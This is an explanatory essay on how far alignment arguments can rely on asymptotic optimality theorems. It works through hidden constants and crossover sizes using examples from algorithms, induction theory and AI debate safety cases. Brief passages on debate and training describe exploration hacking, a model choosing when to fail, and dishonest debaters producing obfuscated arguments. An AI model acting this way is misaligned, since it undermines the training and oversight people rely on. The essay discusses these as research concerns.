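# How much weight alignment arguments should give to asymptotic optimality results

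## What an asymptotic optimality result says and how alignment arguments use it

An asymptotic optimality result is a theorem that a procedure does as well as any other, either in the limit of large inputs or long times, or up to a factor that does not depend on the input. Computer science has many such theorems about algorithms, and statistics has many about methods that learn from data. Some arguments about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend, use such theorems as premises.

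The procedures in these theorems are often idealised. Solomonoff induction predicts data by weighing every computable hypothesis, and AIXI is an agent that uses such predictions to choose its actions. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences. Universal search runs all programs in parallel until one produces an answer that passes a check. No computer can run Solomonoff induction or AIXI exactly, and logical inductors and universal search are far too slow to use in their general form. Whether a theorem about these procedures bears on a system that somebody will build usually depends on a number missing from the theorem's statement.

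### Hidden constants and crossover sizes

Computer scientists measure an algorithm's running time by how its number of steps grows with the input size n. In O-notation, an algorithm is O(n) if there are two numbers, C and n₀, such that it takes at most Cn steps on every input of size n₀ or more. The notation omits both n₀ and C, which is called the hidden constant.

Suppose that algorithm A takes 100n steps on an input of size n, and algorithm B takes n² steps. A is O(n) and B is O(n²), so A is asymptotically better. On an input of size 10, however, A takes 1,000 steps and B takes 100. Both take 10,000 steps at n = 100, which is the crossover size, and A is faster only above it. B is the better choice for someone whose inputs never exceed 100. If A took 10³⁰n steps instead, it would still be O(n), but the crossover size would be 10³⁰, and A would need 10⁶⁰ steps on an input of that size.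 An algorithm is galactic if it has the best known asymptotic performance but its advantage appears only at input sizes that never occur.

Two asymptotically optimal algorithms can differ completely in whether they are used in practice. Any method that sorts a list of n items by comparing pairs needs on the order of n log n comparisons. Merge sort, which programmers use every day, needs no more than that, so no such method can improve on it by more than a constant factor. Programmers do not use Bernard Chazelle's method for cutting a polygon with n vertices into triangles, although it is also asymptotically optimal, taking a number of steps proportional to n.

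### Program length and the universal prior

In the idealised procedures the hidden constant usually comes from the length of a program. Fix one universal machine, a machine that can run any program supplied to it as a string of bits, and call it the reference machine. The program length l(p) is the number of bits in the program p for that machine. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of an object x is the length of the shortest program that produces it:

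K(x) = min { l(p) : the reference machine outputs x when it runs p }.

A string of a million zeros has a low K because a short loop prints it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a K of about a million, because no program much shorter than the record produces it. No algorithm can compute K for every string.

K depends on the reference machine, but only up to a constant. If c bits are enough to write an interpreter for a second machine on the first, then for every x, x's complexity on the first machine is at most c bits more than on the second. Theorists usually neglect c because it stays fixed while x grows, but for a short x it can be larger than everything else in the formula.

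The universal prior is a probability distribution that gives every computable hypothesis a weight of about 2 to the power of minus its program length. A hypothesis with a 10-bit program gets about one part in a thousand, and one with a 100-bit program gets about 10⁻³⁰. No computable hypothesis gets zero, so enough data can make any of them the most probable. The effect of a program's length, l(p), depends on how it enters a theorem. In Solomonoff induction it adds a term of l(p) bits to a bound on total prediction error, which may be quite tolerable, whereas in universal search it multiplies the running time by about 2 to the power of l(p). For a program of 1,000 bits, about as long as one sentence of English, that factor is roughly 10³⁰¹.

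### Five strengths of guarantee

The theorems that turn up in alignment arguments leave very different amounts open. In rough order, from the strongest down:

1. A bound with stated constants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* describes a method, due to the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, that averages the predictions of the available methods and gives more weight to those with a better record. It has worst-case bounds for the short run as well as a limit theorem. In a textbook version with exponential weights, ten methods to choose from and errors scored between 0 and 1, the average does worse than the best single method by at most √((T/2) ln 10) over T predictions. For T = 10,000 that is a total of about 107, or 0.011 per prediction. Limits of this sort on what a learner loses, valid at every finite time, are regret bounds.

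2. A bound up to an unstated constant. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline how a developer might argue that an AI system doing research inside an AI company is safe. One step concerns a system that goes on training while in use. Given a perfect training objective, its total utility could stay within O(ρk√T) of an aligned system's, where ρ is the most that a single decision can cost, k the delay before retraining and T the number of time steps. Call the hidden constant C. With k = 10, the bound on the average loss per step falls below a hundredth of ρ after a million steps if C is 1, and after 10¹² steps if C is 1,000.

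3. A finite total of errors with no schedule. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) contains a proof that, in deterministic environments, a certain kind of agent falls short of the optimum by more than a chosen amount at only a limited number of steps. The theorem limits how many bad steps there are and leaves their dates open. An agent with a thousand of them to come may get through them in an hour, or make one a year for a thousand years.

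4. Convergence with no computable rate. A rate is a computable statement of how fast a procedure approaches its limit. The probabilities of a logical inductor do converge, but according to *some criticisms of the logical induction paper*, an online critique, no computable function gives the time one would have to wait. Convergence can also be weak in a second way. Under the "weak" optimality of *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), only the agent's average performance has to converge, so it can make infinitely many bad mistakes as long as they take up a vanishing fraction of its time.

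5. An ideal that no computer can run. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents an agent called Inq, which looks a bounded distance ahead and whose performance converges to the optimum in every computable environment. Inq is uncomputable, and no computable policy has that property for the whole class.

The order is rough because it mixes speed with computability. Solomonoff induction is at the bottom of the list because no computer can run it, although its explicit bound on total error would otherwise put it near the top.

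### The finite-prefix argument

A procedure A is asymptotically optimal if its shortfall against the best rival tends to zero. This means that for every margin ε, there is a time N(ε) after which A's shortfall stays below ε. Suppose a second procedure, B, does anything for its first 10¹⁰⁰ steps (it might give only false answers) and then does what A would do with the data available. For every ε, B's shortfall stays below ε after N(ε) or step 10¹⁰⁰, whichever is later, so B is also asymptotically optimal.

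Anything that follows from asymptotic optimality alone must be true of both A and B, and B is useless for 10¹⁰⁰ steps. A computer performing 10¹⁸ steps a second since the Big Bang would have completed about 4 × 10³⁵ by now. So a limit result without a rate implies nothing about any period that matters.

The same manoeuvre works on bounds with an unstated constant. Suppose A loses at most C√T in its first T steps, and no single step can lose more than ρ. B then loses at most 10¹⁰⁰ρ + C√T, which is no more than (10¹⁰⁰ρ + C)√T. B's loss is therefore still O(√T), because the notation omits the constant. Only a stated constant rules this out. For example, a procedure that provably makes at most 1,000 errors cannot err for 10¹⁰⁰ steps.

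An agent that acts on the world may do irreversible harm in its early steps and still count as asymptotically optimal. This is because the usual definitions compare it with the best policy *in the same situation*, as *AIXIjs* (2017), an account of demonstration software for such agents, explains. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* gives the extreme case of an agent that destroys itself on the first step and receives zero reward from then on, whatever it does. The best policy in that position would also receive zero, so the agent is asymptotically optimal. Measuring total loss from the first step would count the damage, but nobody can guarantee a bound on that total in environments with many traps, from which an agent cannot recover.

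All this concerns what we can infer from a theorem. The procedure may perform much better than the theorem guarantees. Merge sort is quick on short lists as well as long ones, but we know that from reading the algorithm and timing it, and the asymptotic result adds no evidence for it.

### The long run in the philosophy of induction

Philosophers argued over the same gap for much of the twentieth century. In the 1930s Hans Reichenbach accepted David Hume's conclusion that nobody can show an inductive inference to be even probably correct, but offered a practical defence of induction. His "straight rule" estimates the long-run frequency of an event, such as heads in a series of coin tosses, as the frequency observed so far. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, he argued that if the frequency has a limit, the rule will eventually come within any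 chosen margin of it and stay there, and that if it has no limit, no method will find one. Reichenbach compared the position to that of a doctor who cannot promise that an operation will save the patient, but knows that nothing else could.

Critics answered with Keynes's remark that in the long run we are all dead. A more technical objection, pressed by Wesley Salmon, is that infinitely many rules pass Reichenbach's test. If the straight rule is changed by any correction that shrinks to zero as observations accumulate, the new rule has the same limit. The Internet Encyclopedia gives an example in which the correction pulls the estimate towards one half. After a single toss that lands heads, the straight rule gives a frequency of 1 and the rival gives 0. After two heads, they give 1 and 1/2. After eight tosses with three heads in all, they give 0.375 and about 0.406, and the gap keeps closing.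 A correction that stays large for 10¹⁰⁰ tosses and then vanishes would also pass, which is the finite-prefix argument again.

Reichenbach replied that the straight rule is simpler to handle. That concedes the point, since being simpler to handle has no bearing on which rule is closer to the truth today. Salmon himself tried to exclude the rival rules in *On Vindicating Induction* (a 1960s paper, online 2022) by arguing that they lead to contradictions under certain extra conditions, including a criterion of "linguistic invariance". Even if that argument succeeds, it relies on the extra conditions rather than on convergence to exclude the rivals.

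Bayesian learning theory has its own convergence theorems. For any hypothesis about a sequence of coin flips, an agent that updates its probabilities on the flips assigns probability one to eventually converging to the truth. *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth* (2022) reports the philosopher Gordon Belot's complaint that an agent so sure of its eventual success lacks a minimum of modesty. The standard theorem also gives no single schedule on which errors shrink for all sequences. *Almost-Uniform Bayesian Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity* (2026) deals with a stronger property, under which errors shrink on a shared schedule for all sequences outside one event of small probability.

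Hanti Lin accepts the critics' objection but still keeps convergence as a standard. Lin's example in *Convergence to the Truth* (2024) is the question whether all ravens are black. An inquirer observes ravens one at a time and assumes that a nonblack one, if any exists, will eventually turn up. Ideally, the inquirer's method would converge *uniformly*, meaning that there is a single number n such that the method is right from n observations onwards in every possible world. No method achieves this, because the first nonblack raven may always be the next one. *Pointwise* convergence requires only that each world have some such n, which may differ from world to world. Ordinary induction, which answers "yes" until a counterexample appears, converges pointwise. So does a method that answers "no" for a while without evidence before following the same rule.

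Lin responds by requiring the highest standard that some method can meet. He adds stability to pointwise convergence: once a method has the true answer, it must never drop it. Convergence is a requirement about the long run and stability applies at all times, and together they restrict what a method may answer now. It may never answer "no" after seeing only black ravens. Suppose a method does so after n ravens. Convergence requires it to switch to "yes" eventually if all ravens are black, say after m ravens. But if the first m ravens are black and the next one is white, "no" was the true answer, and the method had dropped it by m, which violates stability.

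This answers the claim that convergence can never constrain what one does now, but the constraint is limited. A method that suspends judgment for the first 10¹⁰⁰ ravens and then proceeds by ordinary induction is both convergent and stable, so Lin's two conditions exclude perverse early answers but not useless ones. Ruling out the delay requires a further condition on speed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a result of this kind by Oliver Schulte, which shows that the usual inductive method is the only one that reaches the truth as efficiently as possible with the fewest changes of mind. Even this further condition does not guarantee that the answer at any given stage is close to the truth.

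The critics ask too much when they demand a bound on how long convergence takes, because some problems allow none. Lin (2022) points out in *Modes of Convergence to the Truth* that in the raven problem, every method must converge arbitrarily late in some worlds, or never.

Convergence is still useful as a minimum standard. Lin (2024), in *Unified Inductive Logic*, observes that statisticians and machine-learning theorists already treat it this way. They call it consistency and require at least that much of an estimator or a learning algorithm, with rates of convergence as a higher standard. Some methods fail to meet the minimum. Garrabrant (2015), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, gives the example of an approach modelled on Solomonoff induction that never converges to the correct probabilities for the output of a simple Turing machine. Identifying such a failure is useful because more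 computing time will not fix it.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy holds that a method without long-run success cannot have short-run success either. This is true only if success means reaching the truth and never losing it. A forecaster that predicts very well for a thousand years and badly afterwards fails the long-run test, but it is still useful to the people who rely on it during those thousand years.

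### Four uses in alignment arguments

Alignment arguments put these theorems to at least four uses, and each needs a different quantity to be small.

Debate is a proposed training method in which two AI systems argue over an answer and a human judges them. Buhl and colleagues cite a theorem that a judge who does only a polynomial amount of work can get correct answers to any question in NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions take exponentially long to check. The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, play optimally and can cross-examine each other. It shows that a weak judge could in principle supervise a far stronger system, however much computation the debaters need. To conclude that a developer could supervise a real system this way, we also need to know that the debaters require little computation. Buhl and colleagues wrote that it remained unclear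 whether debate works when the debaters' computing power is limited. The alignment team at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses the term "asymptotic guarantee" for a proof that a process with "enough resources", such as training time and good human data, will meet some specification. The important figure is how much of these resources is enough. In 2025 the team said it was far from being able to build a safety case on such guarantees.

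In other arguments, the theorem describes an ideal that real systems approach. Arguments that treat a language model as an approximation to Solomonoff induction have this form. The debate proposal also contains an argument of this kind: the goal is a game in which both players are honest at equilibrium, and training is expected to move the models towards that equilibrium. These arguments require the trained system to be close to the ideal, in the respect that matters for safety, at a feasible training budget. There are reasons to doubt that it will be. Models might avoid certain high-scoring strategies in training so that training does not reinforce them, which researchers call exploration hacking. The convergence theorems of learning theory also assume convexity, which neural network training lacks. As UK AISI notes, even a successful guarantee would normally be for a success rate of 1 −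 ε. At ε = 0.0001, a system that produces a million outputs a day still fails a hundred times a day. Random failures at that rate may be tolerable in a low-stakes application, but a capable model that could choose when to fail would be far more dangerous at the same ε.

A third use is to predict how advanced systems will behave. According to *AIXIjs*, an agent in an uncertain environment with traps can be asymptotically optimal only if it explores so boldly that it eventually falls into traps. Inferring from this that very capable agents will run catastrophic experiments requires assuming that the behaviour appears soon, because the theorem sets no limit on the waiting time. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) informally states the underlying requirement that the agent explore infinitely often, each time for as long as its effective horizon, the stretch of future that carries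 most of the weight in its decisions. An agent whose experiments begin at steps 10¹⁰⁰, 10²⁰⁰, 10³⁰⁰ and so on still explores infinitely often. The prediction also assumes that builders will want asymptotic optimality, and the theorem gives them a good reason to prefer an agent without it.

Finally, a theorem may be a barrier. In *Computational Complexity Theory*, a page of its research agenda, UK AISI asks for impossibility results about the oversight of AI systems as well as formal guarantees. The best-known obstacle to debate is the obfuscated argument, a flawed argument that a dishonest debater can produce in polynomial time but an honest one would need exponential time to refute. A barrier matters in practice only if the hard cases begin at a small size. If refuting an argument of length n takes 2ⁿ steps, a machine that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second needs about a second for n = 60 and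 some 40 billion years for n = 120. If it takes 2^(n/100) steps, which is still exponential, the machine needs those same times for n = 6,000 and n = 12,000, and many real arguments would be short enough to refute.

The hard cases must also occur in practice. The theorem that no computable policy is strongly asymptotically optimal covers the class of all computable environments, but for a finite class Inq itself would be computable. Similarly, Buhl and colleagues expected a newer debate protocol to avoid obfuscated arguments, assuming that the reasoning under debate is not sensitive to small errors in its input probabilities. If that assumption fails, the protocol returns no answer.

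## How to work out the size at which an optimal procedure starts to pay

The comparison of 100n steps with n² steps had an exact answer because both constants were known. Published algorithms rarely come with their constants, but four steps are usually enough to find out whether the crossover size is small enough to occur in practice.

1. Write down both running times with their constants. For the rival, take the method people actually use, which is often not the previous record holder. If a paper omits a constant, set it to 1 and remember that the answer will probably flatter the new algorithm.
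2. Read the new algorithm for a branch that hands small inputs to some other method. Below that threshold the new algorithm simply is the other method, whatever its running time in the limit.
3. Solve for the input size at which the two running times are equal. Only the ratio of the constants matters here. If the new algorithm's constant is r times the old one's, the new algorithm wins once its asymptotic saving exceeds r.
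4. Compare the crossover size, and the number of steps needed at that size, with physical limits.

Recht (2026), in *Galactus the Devourer*, puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10⁸⁰, or 2²⁶⁶. No computer will store an input with more items than that. Time is a tighter limit. A large AI training run takes about 10²⁶ operations, or 2⁸⁶. With a constant of 1, a linear algorithm could process 10²⁶ items in that many operations, a quadratic one 10¹³ and a cubic one about 5 × 10⁸.

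The input size at which one algorithm becomes faster than another needs to be checked separately from the number of steps it takes at that size. Recht's example of a bad polynomial running time is n¹⁰⁰⁰. It drops below 2ⁿ at about n = 13,747, which is an ordinary input size, but both algorithms then need about 2¹³⁷⁴⁷ steps, far too many for either to ever finish.

The crossover depends far more on how fast the saving grows than on the constant. The table gives the crossover for several kinds of saving, using base-2 logarithms.

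| Factor saved in the limit | Crossover size for ratio r | r = 2 | r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | r | 2 | 10 |
| n^0.1 | r¹⁰ | 1,024 | 10¹⁰ |
| log n | 2^r | 4 | 1,024 |
| (log n)^(1/3) | 2^(r³) | 256 | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ |
| n^0.001 | r¹⁰⁰⁰ | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ |

A tenfold constant is inconvenient but manageable in the first three rows. In the fourth row it makes the crossover permanently unreachable, and in the last row a factor of two is enough to do that.

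### A large constant

A sorting network is a fixed schedule of comparisons, grouped into stages so that all the comparisons in a stage can run at once. Ken Batcher's 1968 design sorts 2ᵏ items in k(k + 1)/2 stages. In 1983 Miklós Ajtai, János Komlós and Endre Szemerédi found a network, now called AKS, that needs only Ck stages for some constant C. No network can improve on that by more than a constant factor.

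AKS takes Ck stages and Batcher's method takes k(k + 1)/2. These are equal when k = 2C − 1, so AKS needs fewer stages only above 2^(2C−1) items. Michael Paterson's simplified version of AKS, from 1990, has a C of about 6,100, which puts the crossover at about 2^12199 items. For a million items, where k is about 20, it needs about 122,000 stages and Batcher's method needs 210. Donald Knuth wrote in 1998 that Batcher's method is much better unless the number of items exceeds the combined memory of every computer on Earth, and the crossover for Paterson's version is even higher than that.

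Paterson's constant comes from a proof, but we can measure an algorithm's constant once somebody has written the program. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all the points of a network. A randomised algorithm finds one in an expected time proportional to n, the size of the network, whereas Otakar Borůvka's method from the 1920s can take longer by a factor of log n. The constants measured from a public implementation of the randomised algorithm put its crossover with Borůvka's method at about 10¹⁵² points and links. A constant about 500 times larger is enough to put the crossover there, because the randomised algorithm saves only a factor of log n, and log₂(10¹⁵²) is about 505.

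O-notation leaves out constant factors, but a small difference in their ratio can determine whether the crossover is at a size that occurs in practice. In 2025 Ran Duan and colleagues published an algorithm that finds the shortest routes from one starting point in O(m log^(2/3) n) steps, for a network of n points and m links. Dijkstra's algorithm, the usual choice since 1959, takes about m log n steps on sparse networks, so the new algorithm saves a factor of (log n)^(1/3). If its constant is three times Dijkstra's, the crossover is at 2²⁷, or about 130 million points, and some real networks are that large. At four times Dijkstra's constant the crossover is at 2⁶⁴ points, and at seven times it is at 2³⁴³, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

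Constants can be far larger. A graph H is a *minor* of a graph G if we can turn G into H by deleting points and links and merging linked points. For any fixed H, Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour found a way to test whether H is a minor of a graph with n points in O(n³) steps, and later work reduced this to O(n²). The hidden constant depends on the size of H. When H has only four points, the constant in the general method exceeds a tower of powers, 2^(2^(2^…)), that is 65,536 twos high. A tower of just five twos has 19,729 digits, so step 3 is unnecessary here because the crossover size would be far beyond any practical input.

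### A tiny gain in the exponent

An algorithm with a modest constant is still useless if its saving grows too slowly. 3SUM asks whether any three of n numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes on the order of n² steps, and for decades nobody improved on it by more than powers of log n. All-pairs shortest paths asks for the shortest distance between every two points of a network, and its textbook method takes n³ steps. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) solves 3SUM in O(n^1.9992) steps and all-pairs shortest paths in O(n^2.9995), using an algorithm that Anthropic's model Claude discovered. Both results refute hypotheses that researchers had assumed in many proofs that other problems are hard.

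If the old and new constants are equal, which is a generous assumption, the saving for 3SUM is a factor of n^0.0008, which reaches two when n = 2^(1/0.0008) = 2¹²⁵⁰. For all-pairs shortest paths, the saving is a factor of n^0.0005, which reaches two at n = 2²⁰⁰⁰. The same paper has a randomised algorithm for 3SUM on real numbers with an expected time of O(n^1.998). This lowers the required n to 2⁵⁰⁰, which is still far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

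It is often more informative to work backwards and calculate how large the new algorithm's constant can be before it cancels the gain. In 10²⁶ steps the textbook method for 3SUM handles 10¹³ numbers. At that size the new algorithm's gain, n^0.0008, is a factor of 1.024, so a constant 3 per cent larger than the old one cancels it. With one number for every atom in the universe, the margin rises to 16 per cent. For all-pairs shortest paths with the same number of steps, it is 1 per cent. A sophisticated algebraic algorithm is unlikely to have a constant within 3 per cent of that of a short double loop.

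The exponent is so small because savings shrink as they pass through the construction. The central step multiplies two thin matrices, one N × D and the other D × N, when only some entries of the result are wanted. It finds up to N²/√D wanted entries in O(N²/D^0.063) operations, provided D is no more than N^(1/18). For D^0.063 to reach two, D has to be about 60,000, so N must be at least 60,000¹⁸, or about 2²⁸⁶. An input that large is already beyond physical limits, and translating 3SUM into matrices reduces the saving further.

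The crossover size can also depend on which algorithm the new one is compared with. The previous record for all-pairs shortest paths was a 2018 algorithm by Ryan Williams that improves on n³ by a factor of 2^(c√log n) for some constant c. If c is 1, the new algorithm overtakes it only when 0.0005 log n exceeds √log n, which means n must exceed 2^(4,000,000). Someone who wants to compute routes should instead use the crossover with the textbook method, which is much smaller.

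A large drop in the exponent can matter at practical sizes. *What AI math is like* (Vitalik, 2026) mentions a rumoured attack on elliptic curves, which protect many digital signatures, that would take about n^(1/3) steps, where n is the size of the group of points on the curve. The best general attacks take about n^(1/2). For a curve with n near 2²⁵⁶, the new attack would cut the work from 2¹²⁸ steps to about 2⁸⁵, or 5 × 10²⁵. The attack is unconfirmed and its constant is unknown, but this estimate is roughly the amount of computation in a large training run, so the exponent alone would not justify dismissing the attack as galactic.

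At the other extreme is integer multiplication. The best earlier algorithm multiplies two n-bit numbers in O(n log n) steps, and most specialists believed that nobody could do better. In October 2026 OpenAI published one that takes O(n(log n)^(1−ε)). According to Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, ε was 2⁻¹⁸² in the first write-up. With equal constants, the time halves when (log n)^ε = 2, which gives

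log n = 2^(2¹⁸²).

The exponent of the *logarithm* of the input size here is 2¹⁸², or about 6 × 10⁵⁴. On a multiplication that takes 10²⁶ steps, the saving is less than 10⁻²⁸ of a step. Vitalik traces the gain to a rearrangement of additions and subtractions that helps slightly when the algorithm can process very many large blocks together. Harvey nevertheless considers the improvement enormous, because earlier records improved on each other by factors that grow far more slowly still.

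Gains in the quality of an answer can be just as small. The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest tour through a set of points. In 1976 Nicos Christofides and Anatoliy Serdyukov independently found a fast algorithm that produces a tour at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest, if a direct route is never longer than a detour. Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026) recounts how Karlin, Klein and Oveis Gharan lowered the 1.5 by 1/10³⁶ in 2020. If the shortest tour were as long as the observable universe is wide, this would lower the guaranteed maximum length by about a nanometre.

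### A threshold below which the method is brute force

The multiplication algorithm that OpenAI improved on is impractical for a different reason. David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven proved their O(n log n) bound with a method that works in 1,729 dimensions, and their proof applies only to numbers with at least 2^(1729¹²) bits. The exponent is about 7 × 10³⁸. For shorter numbers the algorithm uses an older method, so there is no crossover between the two to solve for below that size.

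The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) in October 2026 is a much-discussed case of the same kind. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding out whether n variables can each be set to true or false so that all of m clauses are satisfied. Each clause offers three alternatives, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". Exhaustive search tries all 2ⁿ assignments, but better methods have existed for decades. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes one by Burkhard Monien and Ewald Speckenmeyer from 1985 whose running time grows as 1.618ⁿ. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that there is a limit to such improvements. Under their hypothesis, there is some constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case.

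OpenAI's algorithm breaks through any such floor. As Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), its running time is

(n + m)^O(1) · 2^(O(n log log n / √log n)).

Because log log n / √log n tends to zero, the exponent is eventually smaller than cn for every positive c. How soon this happens depends on the constant C hidden in the exponent. If we ignore the first factor, the formula falls below 2ⁿ when C log log n is less than √log n. If C is 1, n must exceed 2¹⁶, or 65,536 variables, and large industrial problems are bigger than that. If C is 2, n must exceed 2²⁵⁶, which is close to the number of atoms in the universe. If C is 16, n must exceed 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶. Doubling C therefore matters far more than doubling a constant that multiplies the running time, which would only double the time.

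In this case we do not have to guess C, because the algorithm has a brute-force branch. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, used the settings in OpenAI's paper to calculate the size at which the algorithm first does anything other than try every assignment, a number OpenAI had not published. The algorithm in the main text uses exhaustive search for every formula with fewer than 2^(10¹⁰) variables. The version in Appendix D, which achieves the stated bound, uses exhaustive search for every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ (about 10³⁹⁴⁵⁶) variables and clauses. Szeider published a short script that reproduces both thresholds in exact integer arithmetic.

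A formula with one variable for each atom in the universe would have about 2²⁶⁶ variables. OpenAI's algorithm is then exhaustive search on every formula that any computer could hold. With 100 variables, it tries up to 1.3 × 10³⁰ assignments, while the method from 1985 takes up to about 1.618¹⁰⁰, or 8 × 10²⁰, steps. Ignoring the smaller factors in both, OpenAI's algorithm is more than a billion times slower at that size.

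Recht gives a different threshold, 10^(10²⁵) variables, which he got by asking ChatGPT about the paper. Szeider's thresholds are far smaller and anyone can check them, so they are better to use. *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (Alkan, 2026) reports unattributed estimates of about 10²³⁸⁹ variables for the slightly weaker bound that OpenAI checked by computer.

Anthropic published a separate refutation a day after OpenAI. Anthropic (2026), in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, states the running time as 2^(o(n)), which means only that the exponent divided by n tends to zero, so it gives no threshold. Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, attributes a crossover above 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ variables to Anthropic's own analysis. This second-hand figure is for the crossover with exhaustive search, so the crossover with the 1985 method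 must be at least as large. The figures for the two companies' algorithms differ by thousands of orders of magnitude, but even the lowest is more than 2,300 orders of magnitude above the number of atoms.

A later simplification has its hidden quantities in a different place. Cook quotes a version by Shiva Kintali that solves 3-SAT, for any fixed ε > 0, in

C_ε (n + m + 1)^(c_ε) · 2^(εn)

steps. With ε = 0.1, the last factor is only 2¹⁰⁰ for a formula of 1,000 variables. But C_ε and c_ε depend on ε, and nothing in the formula limits how fast they grow as ε shrinks. Whoever chooses a small ε to tame the exponential may pay for it many times over in the other two factors.

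Translating a problem into another form can also change the size of the input. Fortnow points out that the refutation gives no new result for the travelling salesman problem, even though any instance of it can be translated into 3-SAT. The translation produces too many variables. If N cities became N² variables, even an algorithm that needed only 2^(n/log n) steps for n variables would need 2^(N²/(2 log N)) steps, which is worse than the about 2ᴺ steps that existing methods take. The n in step 3 should therefore be the size after translation.

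The refutation affects arguments that use ETH to rule out fast algorithms much more than it affects anyone solving 3-SAT. Szeider notes that all the lower bounds derived from ETH, or from its stronger variant SETH, now rest on a false premise. Fortnow adds that the conclusions may still be true. ETH can no longer support an argument that a task is infeasible for AI systems, but the refutation doesn't make the task any easier at the sizes that occur in practice.

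### Common mistakes

Judging an algorithm by its exponent alone can make it look better or worse than it is in practice. When Jack Edmonds proposed a mathematical definition of a "good" algorithm in 1965, he warned against applying any such criterion rigidly. Recht quotes him asking how good the simplex method is by that standard. The simplex method solves linear programs, which are problems of making the best use of limited resources, and mathematicians later constructed inputs on which it takes exponential time. The ellipsoid method, which appeared in 1979, runs in polynomial time but proved much slower in practice, so anyone who chose between the two by their worst-case exponents would have picked the wrong one.

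People also treat an upper bound on a constant as its true value. The AKS constant of 6,100 is the bound Paterson proved in 1990. Two years later Vašek Chvátal lowered it to about 1,830, which moves the crossover from 2¹²¹⁹⁹ items to around 2³⁶⁰⁰. OpenAI's threshold dropped from 2^(10¹⁰) to 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ between the main text and an appendix of one paper. Authors proving only a limit statement have no reason to keep their constants small, and often choose whatever makes the proof short. Harvey hoped in 2019 that refinements would make the 1,729-dimensional multiplication method practical for numbers with billions or trillions of digits.

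The graph-minor constant is misleading in this way because it belongs to one general method, and particular cases can be easy. Suppose H is four points, each linked to the other three. To test whether G contains H as a minor, we repeatedly delete any point with at most one link, replace any point that has exactly two neighbours with a direct link between those neighbours, and merge duplicate links. If everything disappears, G has no such minor. This takes linear time with a small constant, although the general method's constant for four points is too large to write down.

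Szeider's thresholds describe what OpenAI's algorithm does as written, including its brute-force branch, so they are not loose bounds of this sort. Testing on smaller formulas would not reveal a hidden speed-up, but somebody could still design a different algorithm with a lower threshold.

Finally, the non-optimal method may already be good enough. Industrial SAT solvers use conflict-driven clause learning. They guess values for variables, and when the guesses lead to a contradiction, they record a new clause that stops the search from repeating that combination. Their worst-case running time is exponential, yet engineers routinely use them to check chip designs. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the ETH algorithm will ever beat these solvers. He also asks what, apart from breaking codes, people could do with a fast algorithm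 for every NP problem that they cannot already do by other means.

Testing whether a number is prime is a clearer case, because we can put a limit on the faster method's chance of error. In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found the first test that is always right, always runs in polynomial time and depends on no unproved assumption. Programmers mostly use the older Miller–Rabin test, which is much faster but can mistake a composite number for a prime. Each random round fails to detect a composite number with a probability of at most one in four, so after 40 rounds the chance of an error is below 10⁻²⁴.

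## Whether an unusable procedure shows that a usable one will follow

A theorem that some procedure solves a problem, however slowly, proves that the problem is solvable. People who cite such a theorem usually also want to conclude that someone will eventually find a procedure fast enough to use. That doesn't follow logically from the theorem, so support for it has to come from experience with earlier theorems of the same kind, and that record is mixed.

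### Noisy channels and linear programs

In 1948 Claude Shannon proved that every noisy channel has a capacity, and that people can communicate at any rate below it with as few errors as they like. He assigned a random string of bits to each possible message and showed that the average code made this way works well, but he did not construct a specific code that does.

Suppose a channel flips 5 per cent of the bits sent through it. Its capacity is about 0.71 message bits per transmitted bit. A random code that turns 500 message bits into 1,000 transmitted bits will fail, on average, less than once in 10¹² blocks. To decode a single block, however, the receiver has to compare it with 2⁵⁰⁰ candidates, or about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰.

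Robert Gallager, a doctoral student at MIT, found a way around this in 1960. In his low-density parity-check codes, each check covers only a few bits. The receiver passes estimates back and forth between the bits and the checks, and the number of steps in each round is proportional to the block's length. Computers of the time were too weak to make much use of the idea, and almost everybody forgot it. In 1993 a French group came close to Shannon's limit with a different scheme, turbo codes. This prompted researchers to look for similar codes, and David MacKay and Radford Neal rediscovered Gallager's a few years later. By 2001 theorists had designed a low-density parity-check code whose calculated performance limit was within 0.0045 decibels of Shannon's. Wi-Fi and 5G phones now use codes of this type.

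In linear programming, a practical method came sooner. The ellipsoid method of 1979 had a polynomial bound but was slower than the simplex method on real problems. Five years later, Narendra Karmarkar published an interior-point method, which moves through the inside of the set of allowed solutions instead of along its edges. His bound on the number of arithmetic operations is lower than the ellipsoid method's by a factor of n^2.5, or about 30 million for a problem with 1,000 variables. The method was also fast in practice, and commercial solvers now offer interior-point methods alongside simplex.

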